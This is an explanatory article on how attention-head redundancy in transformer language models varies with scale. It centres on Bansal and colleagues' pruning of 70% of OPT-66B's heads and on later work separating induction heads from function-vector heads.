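# How attention head redundancy changes with language model scale

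## What attention heads do and what it means for one to be redundant

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all are transformers, which use small parallel units called attention heads to move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A small transformer has around a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands. Researchers have known since 2019 that they can delete many heads from a trained model with little effect on its test scores. They call such heads redundant.

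How redundancy changes as models grow matters to engineers who want cheaper models and to interpretability researchers, who often study how a model computes an answer by deleting parts of it. The evidence conflicts. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues removed about 70% of the heads of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), however, reports that compression harms larger models more. Some of the disagreement arises because "redundant" can refer to several properties of a head.

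### Inside a transformer block

A transformer keeps a running representation of every token. This is a list of numbers (9,216 of them in OPT-66B) that starts out as a code for the token itself and changes as it passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. Both layers compute a vector from the representation, and the model adds that vector to what was already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, the block turns a representation $z$ into $z'$ as follows:

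$$t = z + \mathrm{Attention}(z), \qquad z' = t + \mathrm{MLP}(t)$$

Each layer adds its output to the representation instead of overwriting it, so a layer that outputs zero leaves the representation unchanged. This is why a trained model still runs after one of its components is deleted.

Write $X$ for the matrix with one row per token. A single head $h$ computes

$$A_h(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q^h)(XW_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) XW_V^h$$

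The three $W$ matrices, learned in training, give each token a query, a key and a value, all vectors of length $d_h$ (128 in OPT-66B). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a matching score. The softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and a mask restricts these weights to the current token and those before it. The head's output for a token is the weighted average of those tokens' values.

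The attention layer adds up the outputs of its $H$ heads after multiplying each by that head's slice $W_O^h$ of a shared output matrix:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(X) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h(X)\,W_O^h$$

To remove a head, researchers set $A_h(X)$ to zero, which drops one term from the sum. The other heads in that layer produce the same outputs as before, but every later layer receives a different input and may produce a different output. An engineer who removes a head permanently can also delete its three matrices and its slice of the output matrix. OPT-66B has 72 heads in each of its 64 layers, or 4,608 in total, and they hold 21.7 billion of the model's parameters.

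*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) gives one theoretical reason for using many heads. In a simplified attention layer, matching queries with keys can store only a limited number of relations between tokens, and relations that share a head interfere with each other. For a fixed total key width, many small heads can therefore store more relations than a few large ones, even when each token needs to attend to just one other. Adler interprets the pruning results as a sign that trained models have room for more relations than they heavily use.

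Heads also take up memory while a model is running. Generating each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so serving software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text. For LLaMA-7B and a text of 2,048 tokens, it takes up about 1.2 GB, compared with about 12 GB for the weights (Agarwal, Acun and colleagues, 2024, *CHAI*). Many newer models shrink the cache with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values and differ only in their queries. Deleting one head of a group frees no cache, because the remaining heads still use the same keys and values.

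### Four kinds of redundancy

Some heads output almost nothing. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it is close to zero when the weight falls on tokens whose value vectors are close to zero. This often happens with a sink token, usually the first in the text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects these heads by comparing the length of their output vectors with the average for the layer. Zeroing such a head changes little because its output was already close to zero, though the same head may be active on a different input.

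Other heads duplicate one another. In one layer of LLaMA-7B, Agarwal and colleagues found that the 32 heads fell into three clusters, with correlations above 0.95 between the attention weights inside each cluster. When they made the heads in a cluster share one attention pattern but keep their own values, accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 79.8% to 77.8%. When the heads shared values as well, it fell to 61.9%. The heads were attending to the same tokens but carrying different information from them. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two heads do the same job, removing either one has a small effect but removing both has a large one.

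A head can also do distinct work that other components make up for when it is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer of a language model and saw another layer compensate, which researchers call self-repair. The compensating component need not resemble the removed one beforehand, so a search for duplicates can miss it. Because of self-repair, removing a head can also understate how much it contributes to the intact model, the problem that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) starts from.

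Finally, a head may do important work that the chosen test does not measure. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zeroed 5 of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points, while the average over four general tests fell by 1.0. Anyone who ran only the general tests would have counted those five heads as redundant. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) had already made a related distinction between redundancy across all tasks and redundancy for a specific task.

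An invented model with four heads and two tasks shows how much these meanings can differ. Heads A and B both copy a name from the prompt, and their outputs are identical. Head C carries the digits needed for addition. Head D outputs almost nothing unless C is missing, in which case its output grows and it carries the digits nearly as well as C did. In this example, a loss of up to two points is acceptable.

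| Heads removed | Finding a name (% correct) | Adding numbers (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 |
| A alone, or B alone | 90 | 80 |
| C alone | 90 | 79 |
| D alone | 90 | 80 |
| A and D | 90 | 80 |
| A and B | 20 | 80 |
| C and D | 90 | 5 |
| A, C and D | 90 | 5 |

The number of heads that can be removed depends on the test. A search for near-zero outputs finds one, D. A search for duplicates also finds one, either A or B. Removing heads one at a time suggests that all four are dispensable, since no single removal lowers the score by more than a point. When heads are removed together and the model is tested on both tasks, two can be removed, one from A and B and one from C and D. If the only test is finding a name, three can be removed.

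The gap between single and joint removal is large in real models too. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the heads of a translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, changed the translation score significantly when removed, and four of those eight removals improved it. But when they removed heads jointly from the whole model, they could take out only about 20% before quality noticeably dropped. The limit was about 40% in BERT, an early language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

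### Share and number

The prunable fraction is the largest share of heads that one can remove within a stated loss on a stated test. If a model has $N$ heads and at least $n$ must stay, the prunable fraction is

$$f = 1 - \frac{n}{N}$$

In the invented model, the prunable fraction is 50% when the test includes both tasks and 75% when it includes only finding a name. A prunable fraction therefore means very little unless the test and the permitted loss are reported with it.

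A model with a higher prunable fraction can still depend on more heads. If a small model needs 60 of its 100 heads, its prunable fraction is 40%. If a larger model needs 180 of its 1,000 heads, its prunable fraction is 82%, even though it needs three times as many heads. The fraction rises whenever the number of heads that must stay grows more slowly than the total. Published results follow the same pattern. Removing 40% of BERT's 144 heads leaves about 86, while removing 70% of OPT-66B's heads leaves about 1,380. The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of training, so the comparison can't measure the effect of size, but it does show that a model can be more redundant and still need more heads. The fraction matters to someone who wants to cut costs, while a researcher who has to explain what each remaining head does will care about how many remain.

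Measured fractions are also lower bounds, since nobody can try every combination of thousands of heads. Researchers instead give each head an importance score, which estimates how much the model's output depends on it, and remove the lowest-scoring heads first. A poor ranking makes a model look less redundant than it is. Michel and colleagues got better results from a score based on gradients (how sensitive the model's error is to a small change in the head's output) than from ranking heads by the damage each did when removed alone. The invented model suggests one way that ranking by single removals can fail, since they don't show that removing A and D together is harmless while removing A and B together severely damages the model.

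### Ways of removing a head

Static removal deletes the same set of heads for every input. Input-by-input removal chooses the heads afresh each time, and can remove a much larger share of them. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran OPT models with 30 to 175 billion parameters twice on each input. They recorded which heads had large outputs on the first run and used only those on the second. On average, they could switch off about 80% of the heads with similar results. But different inputs needed different heads, and they warn that their finding is not the same as head pruning. For example, each input to a model with 100 heads might use only 20, but if every head is essential to some input, almost none can be deleted for all inputs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also choose heads anew on each run, so their counts measure wasted computation and can't be used to decide how many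 heads to delete.

The effect of removing a head also depends on what replaces its output. That output consists of an average part, which is the same for every input, and a part that varies with the input. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, while replacing it with the head's mean output over a reference set of texts removes only the varying part. Suppose a head adds the value 100 to the representation on every input. Later layers will have adapted to that constant, so zeroing the head could do serious damage even though the head carries no information about the text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses this example to justify mean replacement. In its experiments, replacing the first-layer heads of a small transformer with their means raised the model's error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

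Zero replacement is usually the harsher test. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to maintain performance when it used zero replacement. A head's output can also be replaced with its output on another, randomly chosen input, or with the constant that reduces performance least. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares this last option with the standard methods. Experiments that use different replacements can therefore report different prunable fractions for the same model.

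The remaining choice is whether to train the model further. Michel and colleagues changed no weights, so their figures describe the model as originally trained. In the same year Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached an adjustable gate to each head of a translation model and continued training with a penalty on open gates. They closed 38 of 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a 100-point score for the overlap between a translation and a human reference. During this training some functions moved to the surviving heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. Such a result shows how few heads a model can learn to work with, which may be far fewer than it used before. Voita and colleagues also pruned heads throughout the model, leaving 36 of 144. The pruned model scored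 29.06 BLEU, against 29.6 for the full model. A model they trained from scratch with the same 36 heads reached only 28.56.

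## Removing 70 percent of the heads of OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues did no further training after removing heads, so their results describe OPT-66B as Meta AI released it. OPT is a family of language models built as open counterparts to OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes versions with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Anyone could download the versions up to 66 billion, but researchers had to request access to the largest. Bansal and colleagues chose OPT-66B because no larger model of its type was openly available when they ran the experiment. They posted their paper in December 2022 and presented it at the ACL conference in 2023.

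Bansal and colleagues tested the model on 14 tasks. Three ask general-knowledge and science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), and three test common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande). The other eight make up the benchmark that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues introduced in *SuperGLUE* (2019). One of these, COPA, gives a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was the sun rising or the grass being cut. All 14 tasks are multiple choice, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. They ran each task with zero, one and five solved examples in the prompt, which makes 42 combinations.

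### Scoring 4,608 heads

The direct way to find out how much a component matters is to remove it and see how far accuracy falls. If $P_M(D)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ on dataset $D$, and $M\setminus C$ is the model without component $C$, the importance score is

$$I_C(D) = P_M(D) - P_{M\setminus C}(D)$$

This takes one full test run per component. Bansal and colleagues scored all 64 MLP layers of OPT-66B this way on 42 combinations, which took 2,688 runs. Scoring the 4,608 heads the same way would take 193,536 runs, which they judged infeasible.

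For the heads they used the gradient-based score of Michel and colleagues. Imagine multiplying a head's output by a number $\xi$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 once the head is gone. The chain rule gives the rate at which the model's error $L$ changes as $\xi$ moves away from 1:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi} = A_h^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h}$$

If the error changed in a straight line all the way down to $\xi = 0$, removing the head would change it by exactly minus this amount. The score is the average size of that predicted change, ignoring its sign:

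$$I_h(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left|A_h([x;y])^\top \frac{\partial L(y\mid x)}{\partial A_h([x;y])}\right|$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, and $[x;y]$ is the two joined together. The error $L$ is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. One forward and one backward pass over the dataset yield the scores of all 4,608 heads.

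Suppose a head outputs the vector $(2, -1)$ on one example and the gradient is $(0.1, 0.3)$. Their product is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, which predicts that removing the head would raise the error by 0.1. If the product on a second example is $+0.1$, removing the head there would be predicted to lower the error by the same amount. The plain average of the two products is zero, which would make the head look useless, while the average of their absolute values is 0.1. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason, and *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026), which still uses the same score, gives the same explanation. The drawback is that a head that consistently makes the model worse also gets a high score, and so survives pruning.

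The score has other limits. It is based on a linear approximation of what happens as a head is scaled down from intact to absent. Like single removals, it measures each head with all the others in place. It also tracks the probability of the correct answer, while test accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, so a head can strongly affect that probability but barely affect accuracy.

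Removing heads one at a time has since become more practical, at least on small sets of questions. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that masks each head in turn while the model works through a few reasoning problems, then uses the damage to decide which individual weights to delete. With 10–20% of the weights deleted, the method beat Wanda, a standard pruning method that masks nothing, on most combinations of model and test. Because it deletes individual weights rather than whole heads, this result can't show whether scoring heads by removing them one at a time would have let OPT-66B lose more heads.

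### What happened as the heads went

For each of the 42 combinations, Bansal and colleagues sorted the heads from least to most important. They removed the least important 10%, about 461 heads, and tested the model again. They repeated this in steps of 10% up to 90%, without recomputing the scores. They treated the MLP layers the same way, ranking them by the scores from removing each layer on its own.

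Average accuracy over the 14 tasks changed little until about 70% of the heads were removed, leaving about 1,380, and most individual tasks followed a similar pattern. The important heads are mainly in the middle layers. The heads contain 21.7 billion parameters, and 70% of that is 15.2 billion, slightly less than the 15.7 billion or so that Bansal and colleagues report. Either figure is a little less than a quarter of the whole model, because most of its parameters are in the MLP layers.

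A much smaller share of the MLP layers could be removed before accuracy fell. With no examples in the prompt, average accuracy held until about 20% of them were removed, though accuracy on three tasks (PIQA, Winogrande and RTE) held with 30% removed. With one or five examples, the limit was about 10%.

The comparison between 70% of heads and 20% of MLP layers isn't quite fair, because an MLP layer of OPT-66B has about 680 million parameters and a head has about 4.7 million, a ratio of 144 to 1. Removing individual heads can leave the useful part of an attention layer in place, but Bansal and colleagues either removed an entire MLP layer or kept all of it. They might have removed more than 20% if they had scored and removed small groups of units inside the MLP layers. The experiment does show that many of OPT-66B's individual attention heads aren't needed for these tests.

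Bansal and colleagues then removed heads and MLP layers together. For this they stopped using a separate ranking for each task. They averaged each head's scores over all 14 tasks and used this aggregate ranking for everything, with one version for each number of examples. These are the average accuracies with no examples in the prompt:

| Heads removed | No MLP layers removed | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
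|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 57 | 56 | 46 |
| 30% | 57 | 57 | 56 | 49 |
| 50% | 57 | 57 | 55 | 49 |
| 60% | 56 | 57 | 54 | 48 |
| 70% | 53 | 54 | 52 | 42 |

Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLP layers lowers zero-shot accuracy by 5 points, from 57% to 52%. This removes nearly 24 billion parameters, or about 36% of the model. The drop equals the sum of the drops from removing the heads alone (4 points) and the MLP layers alone (1 point). When the prompt contains one or five examples, the same removal lowers accuracy by 13 points.

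In the last column, with 30% of the MLP layers already removed, removing 30% of the heads as well unexpectedly raises the average from 46% to 49%. Some heads may hurt performance in a model this damaged, or the increase may just be noise. Either way, a difference of one or two points elsewhere in the table doesn't mean much.

### Whether different tasks need the same heads

A pruned model is of limited use if each task needs its own set of heads. Bansal and colleagues first compared the tasks' head rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. With no examples in the prompt, the correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.10 to 0.44. All were statistically significant, but with 4,608 heads any correlation above roughly 0.04 would be, so significance is little indication of how much the tasks have in common.

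The lowest correlations all involve ReCoRD, in which the model reads a news article and works out which name is missing from a sentence about it. ReCoRD's ranking has a correlation of 0.13 with the rankings for both COPA and Winogrande, in which the model chooses which of two things in a sentence a gap refers to. ReCoRD's articles are much longer than the sentence or two used in COPA and Winogrande, so ReCoRD may depend more on heads that find things far back in the text.

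As a more practical check, Bansal and colleagues pruned the model with one task's ranking and tested it on another. For COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD, they tried the task's own ranking, the aggregate ranking, and the rankings of the tasks that correlated with it most and least. With no examples in the prompt, the choice of ranking hardly affected accuracy until half of the heads were removed. At 70%, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande fell sharply under the ReCoRD ranking. The gap between rankings was smaller with one example and disappeared with five.

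The fall at 70% occurs even though the tasks appear to share most of their important heads. Of the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, 71% are also in the top 30% for COPA and 76% are in the top 30% for Winogrande. Two unrelated rankings would share about 30%. But keeping ReCoRD's top 30%, about 1,380 heads, still leaves out about 400 that COPA's own ranking would have kept and keeps 400 others instead. Swapping these heads, less than a tenth of the model's total, was enough to do serious damage. Bansal and colleagues take the high overlap as evidence that a common set of heads serves many tasks, but their removal results suggest that this set isn't sufficient by itself, at least when there are no examples in the prompt.

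The overlaps are also hard to square with the correlations. Scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, so that heads in the top 30% have an average rank of 0.85 and the others 0.35. If two rankings agree on 71% of their top 30% and the order is otherwise random, the correlation between them should be about

$$\rho \approx \frac{(0.85-0.35)^2\,(0.3\times 0.71-0.3^2)}{1/12} \approx 0.37$$

where $1/12$ is the variance of the ranks. The published value for ReCoRD and COPA is 0.13. To get from 0.37 down to 0.13, the two tasks would have to put many of the heads within the top group, or within the rest, in opposite orders. That's possible but seems unlikely, and one of the two figures may be wrong. The accuracy results don't depend on either of them.

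Bansal and colleagues also tested the aggregate ranking on MathQA and LAMBADA, two tasks that had not been used to make it. MathQA is a set of multiple-choice word problems that Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *MathQA*, describe as at the level of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. Accuracy on MathQA under the aggregate ranking stayed within one or two points of accuracy under the task's own ranking. On LAMBADA, the aggregate ranking did noticeably worse than the task's own.

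The MathQA result is weaker evidence than it looks. Guessing among the five possible answers scores about 20%, and OPT-66B scored only between 20% and 26% at every stage of the pruning, so no ranking could have lowered its score much. LAMBADA leaves far more room for a difference. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) collects stories whose last word people can guess after reading the whole passage but not after reading only the last sentence. The model has to produce that word with no list of options, so guessing scores close to zero. LAMBADA is therefore the better of the two new tasks for testing the aggregate ranking, and it did reveal a problem.

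Later work on other models also finds that different tasks share some of their important heads. *ALPS* (2025) compares the 10% of heads that matter most for general instructions, for code and for mathematics. The sets for general instructions and code overlap a good deal. The set for mathematics is more distinct, though some heads are important for all three.

### How much the 70% figure can support

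The first difficulty is that some of the 14 tasks can't show much damage, because a model that already scores close to guessing has little room to drop. Wang and colleagues report that always giving the most common answer on a SuperGLUE task scores 65.1% on WSC (deciding whether a pronoun refers to a given noun), 62.3% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and 50% on WiC (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). Zhang and colleagues note that OPT models hover around this level on both BoolQ and WSC, where tiny shifts in probability may decide the score.

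Two of the tasks are also very small. Zhang and colleagues tested on 56 questions for CB, in which the model judges whether a statement follows from a short text, and on 104 for WSC. Five changed answers can move the CB score by 9 points. These are the two tasks on which Bansal and colleagues saw zero-shot accuracy rise after removing 70% of the heads. Noise could easily explain the rise, even if the removed heads had not been hurting accuracy.

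Averaging makes the problem worse. If four of the 14 tasks could not fall any further, the other ten would have to lose an average of 5.6 points to bring the overall average down by 4. The average also can't fall to zero. With half of its MLP layers removed and all of its heads in place, the model still averages 36% with no examples in the prompt. The intact model scores only about 21 points higher, so the 4 points it loses when 70% of its heads are removed under the aggregate ranking are about a fifth of that range.

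Still, tasks on which the model scores near chance can't explain the whole result. OPT-66B scores high on ReCoRD, where the best simple guessing strategy gets 32.5%, and its accuracy there barely changed with up to 50% of heads removed. Accuracy on COPA and Winogrande, where guessing scores 50%, also held steady up to 50% removal and then fell sharply under the wrong ranking, so these tests can detect damage. The finding that OPT-66B can lose half of its heads with little effect on multiple-choice accuracy looks solid, but the claim about 70% needs more qualification.

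The curves that stay flat to 70% come from 42 different rankings of the heads. Bansal and colleagues fitted each ranking to the same task and number of examples on which they then tested the model, so no single set of 1,380 heads produced all of those scores. The aggregate ranking is closer to what an engineer would have to use, because it keeps the same heads for every task. Under that ranking, removing 60% of the heads lowers the average score by one or two points, and removing 70% lowers it by 4 to 7, depending on the number of examples. If a loss of two points is acceptable, the prunable fraction is therefore about 60%. Even this estimate may be slightly high, because the same tasks were used to rank the heads and to test the model.

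The removal method biases the result in the opposite direction. Bansal and colleagues call it a simple greedy approach, which always removes the heads that look least important and never revisits those choices. They cite earlier work showing that greedy removal underestimates how much can be removed, and other work that recomputes the scores after each removal. Their own results also suggest that the method can miss better choices. At 70% removal with no examples in the prompt, accuracy on ReCoRD was higher under the aggregate ranking than under ReCoRD's own, so the ranking made for the task was not the best one available. A better search might find a set smaller than 1,380 heads that does as well on these tests.

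The pruned model might not do as well on other tasks. All 14 tasks tested are in English and only require the model to prefer the right answer to a few wrong ones, whereas writing out a solution requires it to get many tokens right in a row. Bair and colleagues found that removing a single well-chosen head from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 78.5% to 50.4%, with no change in the average on their general tests. This doesn't contradict the OPT-66B result, because they studied a different model and looked for the most damaging head, while Bansal and colleagues looked for the least damaging ones. But the OPT-66B experiment doesn't show that the pruned model could still write a correct solution or a coherent page of text.

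Bansal and colleagues ran this experiment only on OPT-66B, not on the smaller OPT models. Although their paper has "scale" in its title, the experiment can't show whether a larger model has a greater share of heads that can be removed. They suspect that OPT-66B had too little training to use all its parts. In a summary for a wider audience, Amazon Science's *Do large language models really need all those layers*, they extend that suspicion to "quite likely other prominent LLMs". They add that it would be interesting to see how newer models fare, such as those trained to follow instructions.

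## Whether the surviving heads are induction heads

Bansal and colleagues also asked what the important heads of OPT-66B do. Their main candidate was the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had proposed that such heads produce most in-context learning, the ability to do a task from instructions or examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. It tested this by removing heads from very small models, but its evidence for large models was only suggestive.

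### Prefix matching and copying

After the sequence A B C A B, the natural prediction is C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this example to explain why an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's representation, so the representation of C records that C followed a B. At the second B, the induction head's query matches that record and the head attends to C, a step researchers call prefix matching. The head then raises the probability that C comes next, which they call copying.

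Bansal and colleagues scored every head on each step separately, using random tokens so that memorised phrases could not help. For prefix matching they drew a sequence of $L$ different tokens, with $L$ between 25 and 223, and repeated it four times. If $a_{i\to j}$ is the attention weight that a head puts on token $j$ when the model processes token $i$, the score is

$$S_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{1}{3L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{4L}\;\sum_{\substack{j<i\\ x_j=x_i}} a_{i\to j+1}$$

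The inner sum adds up the attention paid to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. A head that always put all its attention on those tokens would score 1, while one that spread its attention evenly over the text would score about 0.03 on the shortest sequences and less on longer ones. The final score is the average over 100 sequences.

The copying test uses a random sequence with no repeats, which goes straight into each head without passing through the earlier layers. Bansal and colleagues converted the head's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then compared the probabilities of the tokens that the head could attend to. If $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$, $\bar p$ is the average over those tokens, and $m$ is the token that received the most attention, the score at one position is

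$$S_{\text{copy}} = \frac{\max(0,\,p_m-\bar p)}{\sum_k \max(0,\,p_k-\bar p)}$$

Suppose four tokens get probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the head attended most to the first. The average is 0.2, so the first token is 0.2 above average and the second is 0.1 above, which gives a score of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. Since the sequence contains no repeats, this test doesn't depend on finding an earlier match. A head that copies whatever it attends to scores high even if it never does prefix matching, so an induction head has to score high on both tests.

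### How far induction heads and important heads overlap in OPT-66B

Only a few of OPT-66B's heads have high prefix-matching scores, and they are in layer 31 or above, out of 64. Many more have high copying scores, mostly in layer 41 or above. The important heads are mostly in the middle layers, so the three groups overlap in some layers but are concentrated in different ones.

To measure the overlap, Bansal and colleagues defined a model's prefix-matching capacity as the sum of its heads' prefix-matching scores, and its copying capacity as the sum of their copying scores. They tracked how much of each capacity remained as they pruned heads using the aggregate ranking. Most of the prefix-matching capacity remained after they removed 20% of the heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%. Copying capacity fell rapidly from the start, which means even unimportant heads can copy.

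Prefix-matching capacity fell slowly at first, which shows that the least important heads do less prefix matching than average. If importance had nothing to do with prefix matching, removing 20% of the heads would remove about 20% of the capacity. But the important heads and the induction heads are not the same set, because prefix-matching capacity didn't hold up for as long as accuracy did. With 60% of the heads removed, accuracy had barely fallen, but prefix-matching capacity was already dropping steeply. The model had therefore lost a good deal of prefix matching that these tests didn't require.

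The totals also don't show whether the strongest induction heads were removed early or late, because thirty heads with scores of 0.03 contribute as much as one head with a score of 0.9. The overlap also varied between tasks. Prefix-matching capacity fell more slowly at first under the rankings for HellaSwag and ReCoRD than under the one for OpenBookQA, and important heads had higher prefix-matching scores when the prompt contained solved examples. Bansal and colleagues concluded that induction heads, along with other heads, contribute to more sophisticated behaviour than copying, but they did not test this by removing the induction heads.

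### Removing the induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran that check on two newer models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked heads by prefix matching alone because the OPT-66B results suggested that copying is too common to identify induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98.

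They removed the top 1% of heads and then the top 3%, replacing each head's output with its mean over 500 long samples of ordinary English. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. This rules out any damage having come simply from disturbing important layers.

The first tests used invented patterns that the models had to learn from examples in the prompt. In one, a four-letter sequence was labelled "Foo" if it repeated a pair of letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if it was random. In another, each pair of words, such as a fruit and an animal, belonged to one of four classes with meaningless labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50% on the letters and 25% on the words.

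| Test and model | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Words, Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Words, InternLM2-20B | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

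Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B lowered its score on the letter test by 31.6 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 5.4. The larger model lost less in most cases, but the two models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size.

On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over a prompt with none. Removing the 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8% on SUBJ, which tests whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2, which tests whether a film review is positive, the benefit fell by 113%, meaning the examples now lowered accuracy. On ETHOS, which tests hate-speech detection, however, removing these heads had no clearly different effect from removing random ones.

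They also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that prefix matching predicts, such as attention from a colon to the labels that had followed earlier colons. In Llama-3-8B, this did nearly as much damage as removing the top 1% of heads (65.3% on the letter test, against 59.7%). In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads did more damage than removing them (61.2%, against 72.5%). This is probably because a blocked head still has to spread its attention over something, so it adds misleading information, while a removed head adds only a constant.

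These results are strong evidence that a small group of heads matters for learning from examples, and that these heads are useful because they attend to earlier labels. They don't show that the heads merely find and copy a match, since another kind of head also attends to earlier answers.

### Heads that carry a summary of the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about which task the prompt demonstrates. Given the examples "hot: cold, big: small" and the query "clean", a model should produce "dirty", a word that it can't copy from the prompt. They first recorded each head's average output $\bar A_h$ over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in a prompt, which made the examples useless, and put the average output back into one head at a time. The head's score is the resulting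 rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = p\big(y \mid \tilde x,\; A_h := \bar A_h\big) - p\big(y \mid \tilde x\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the shuffled prompt. Summing the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a function vector, and researchers call these heads function-vector heads. In Llama-2-70B, Todd and colleagues built the vector from 100 of the 5,120 heads. Adding it to prompts with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 8.2% to 83.8%, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, but not all do prefix matching on other repeated text.

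This resemblance makes the removal tests of Crosbie and Shutova harder to interpret. Some of the heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads, and blocking attention to the labels would disable either kind.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tried to separate induction heads from function-vector heads. They scored the heads of 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2% by each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still related, since in most models a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

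They then removed between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each head's output with its mean, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They had used other tasks to choose the function-vector heads. Without correction for overlap, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but removing function-vector heads hurt it even more.

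The correction changed the result for induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but protected the top 2% of function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while protecting the top induction heads still substantially reduced performance. The two kinds of removal had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened as models grew. Replacing head outputs with zeros or with another head's output gave similar results.

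Two features of this design favour function-vector heads. Their score measures how much a head helps with few-shot tasks, so it's unsurprising that removing them lowers few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks, whereas the induction score only describes attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt also class 32 of the 45 tasks as abstractive, meaning that the model generally has to produce an answer rather than extract it from the prompt. Heads that copy help less on these tasks than on a test where the answer is always "Foo" or "Bar" and both words are in the examples. The protected group also includes any head that does both jobs, so the experiment shows that larger models can do without induction heads that do little else, but it can't show that prefix matching is useless in the heads that do both.

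*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples. It found that some of these heads push the model away from the correct answer, so this method can select harmful heads along with helpful ones.

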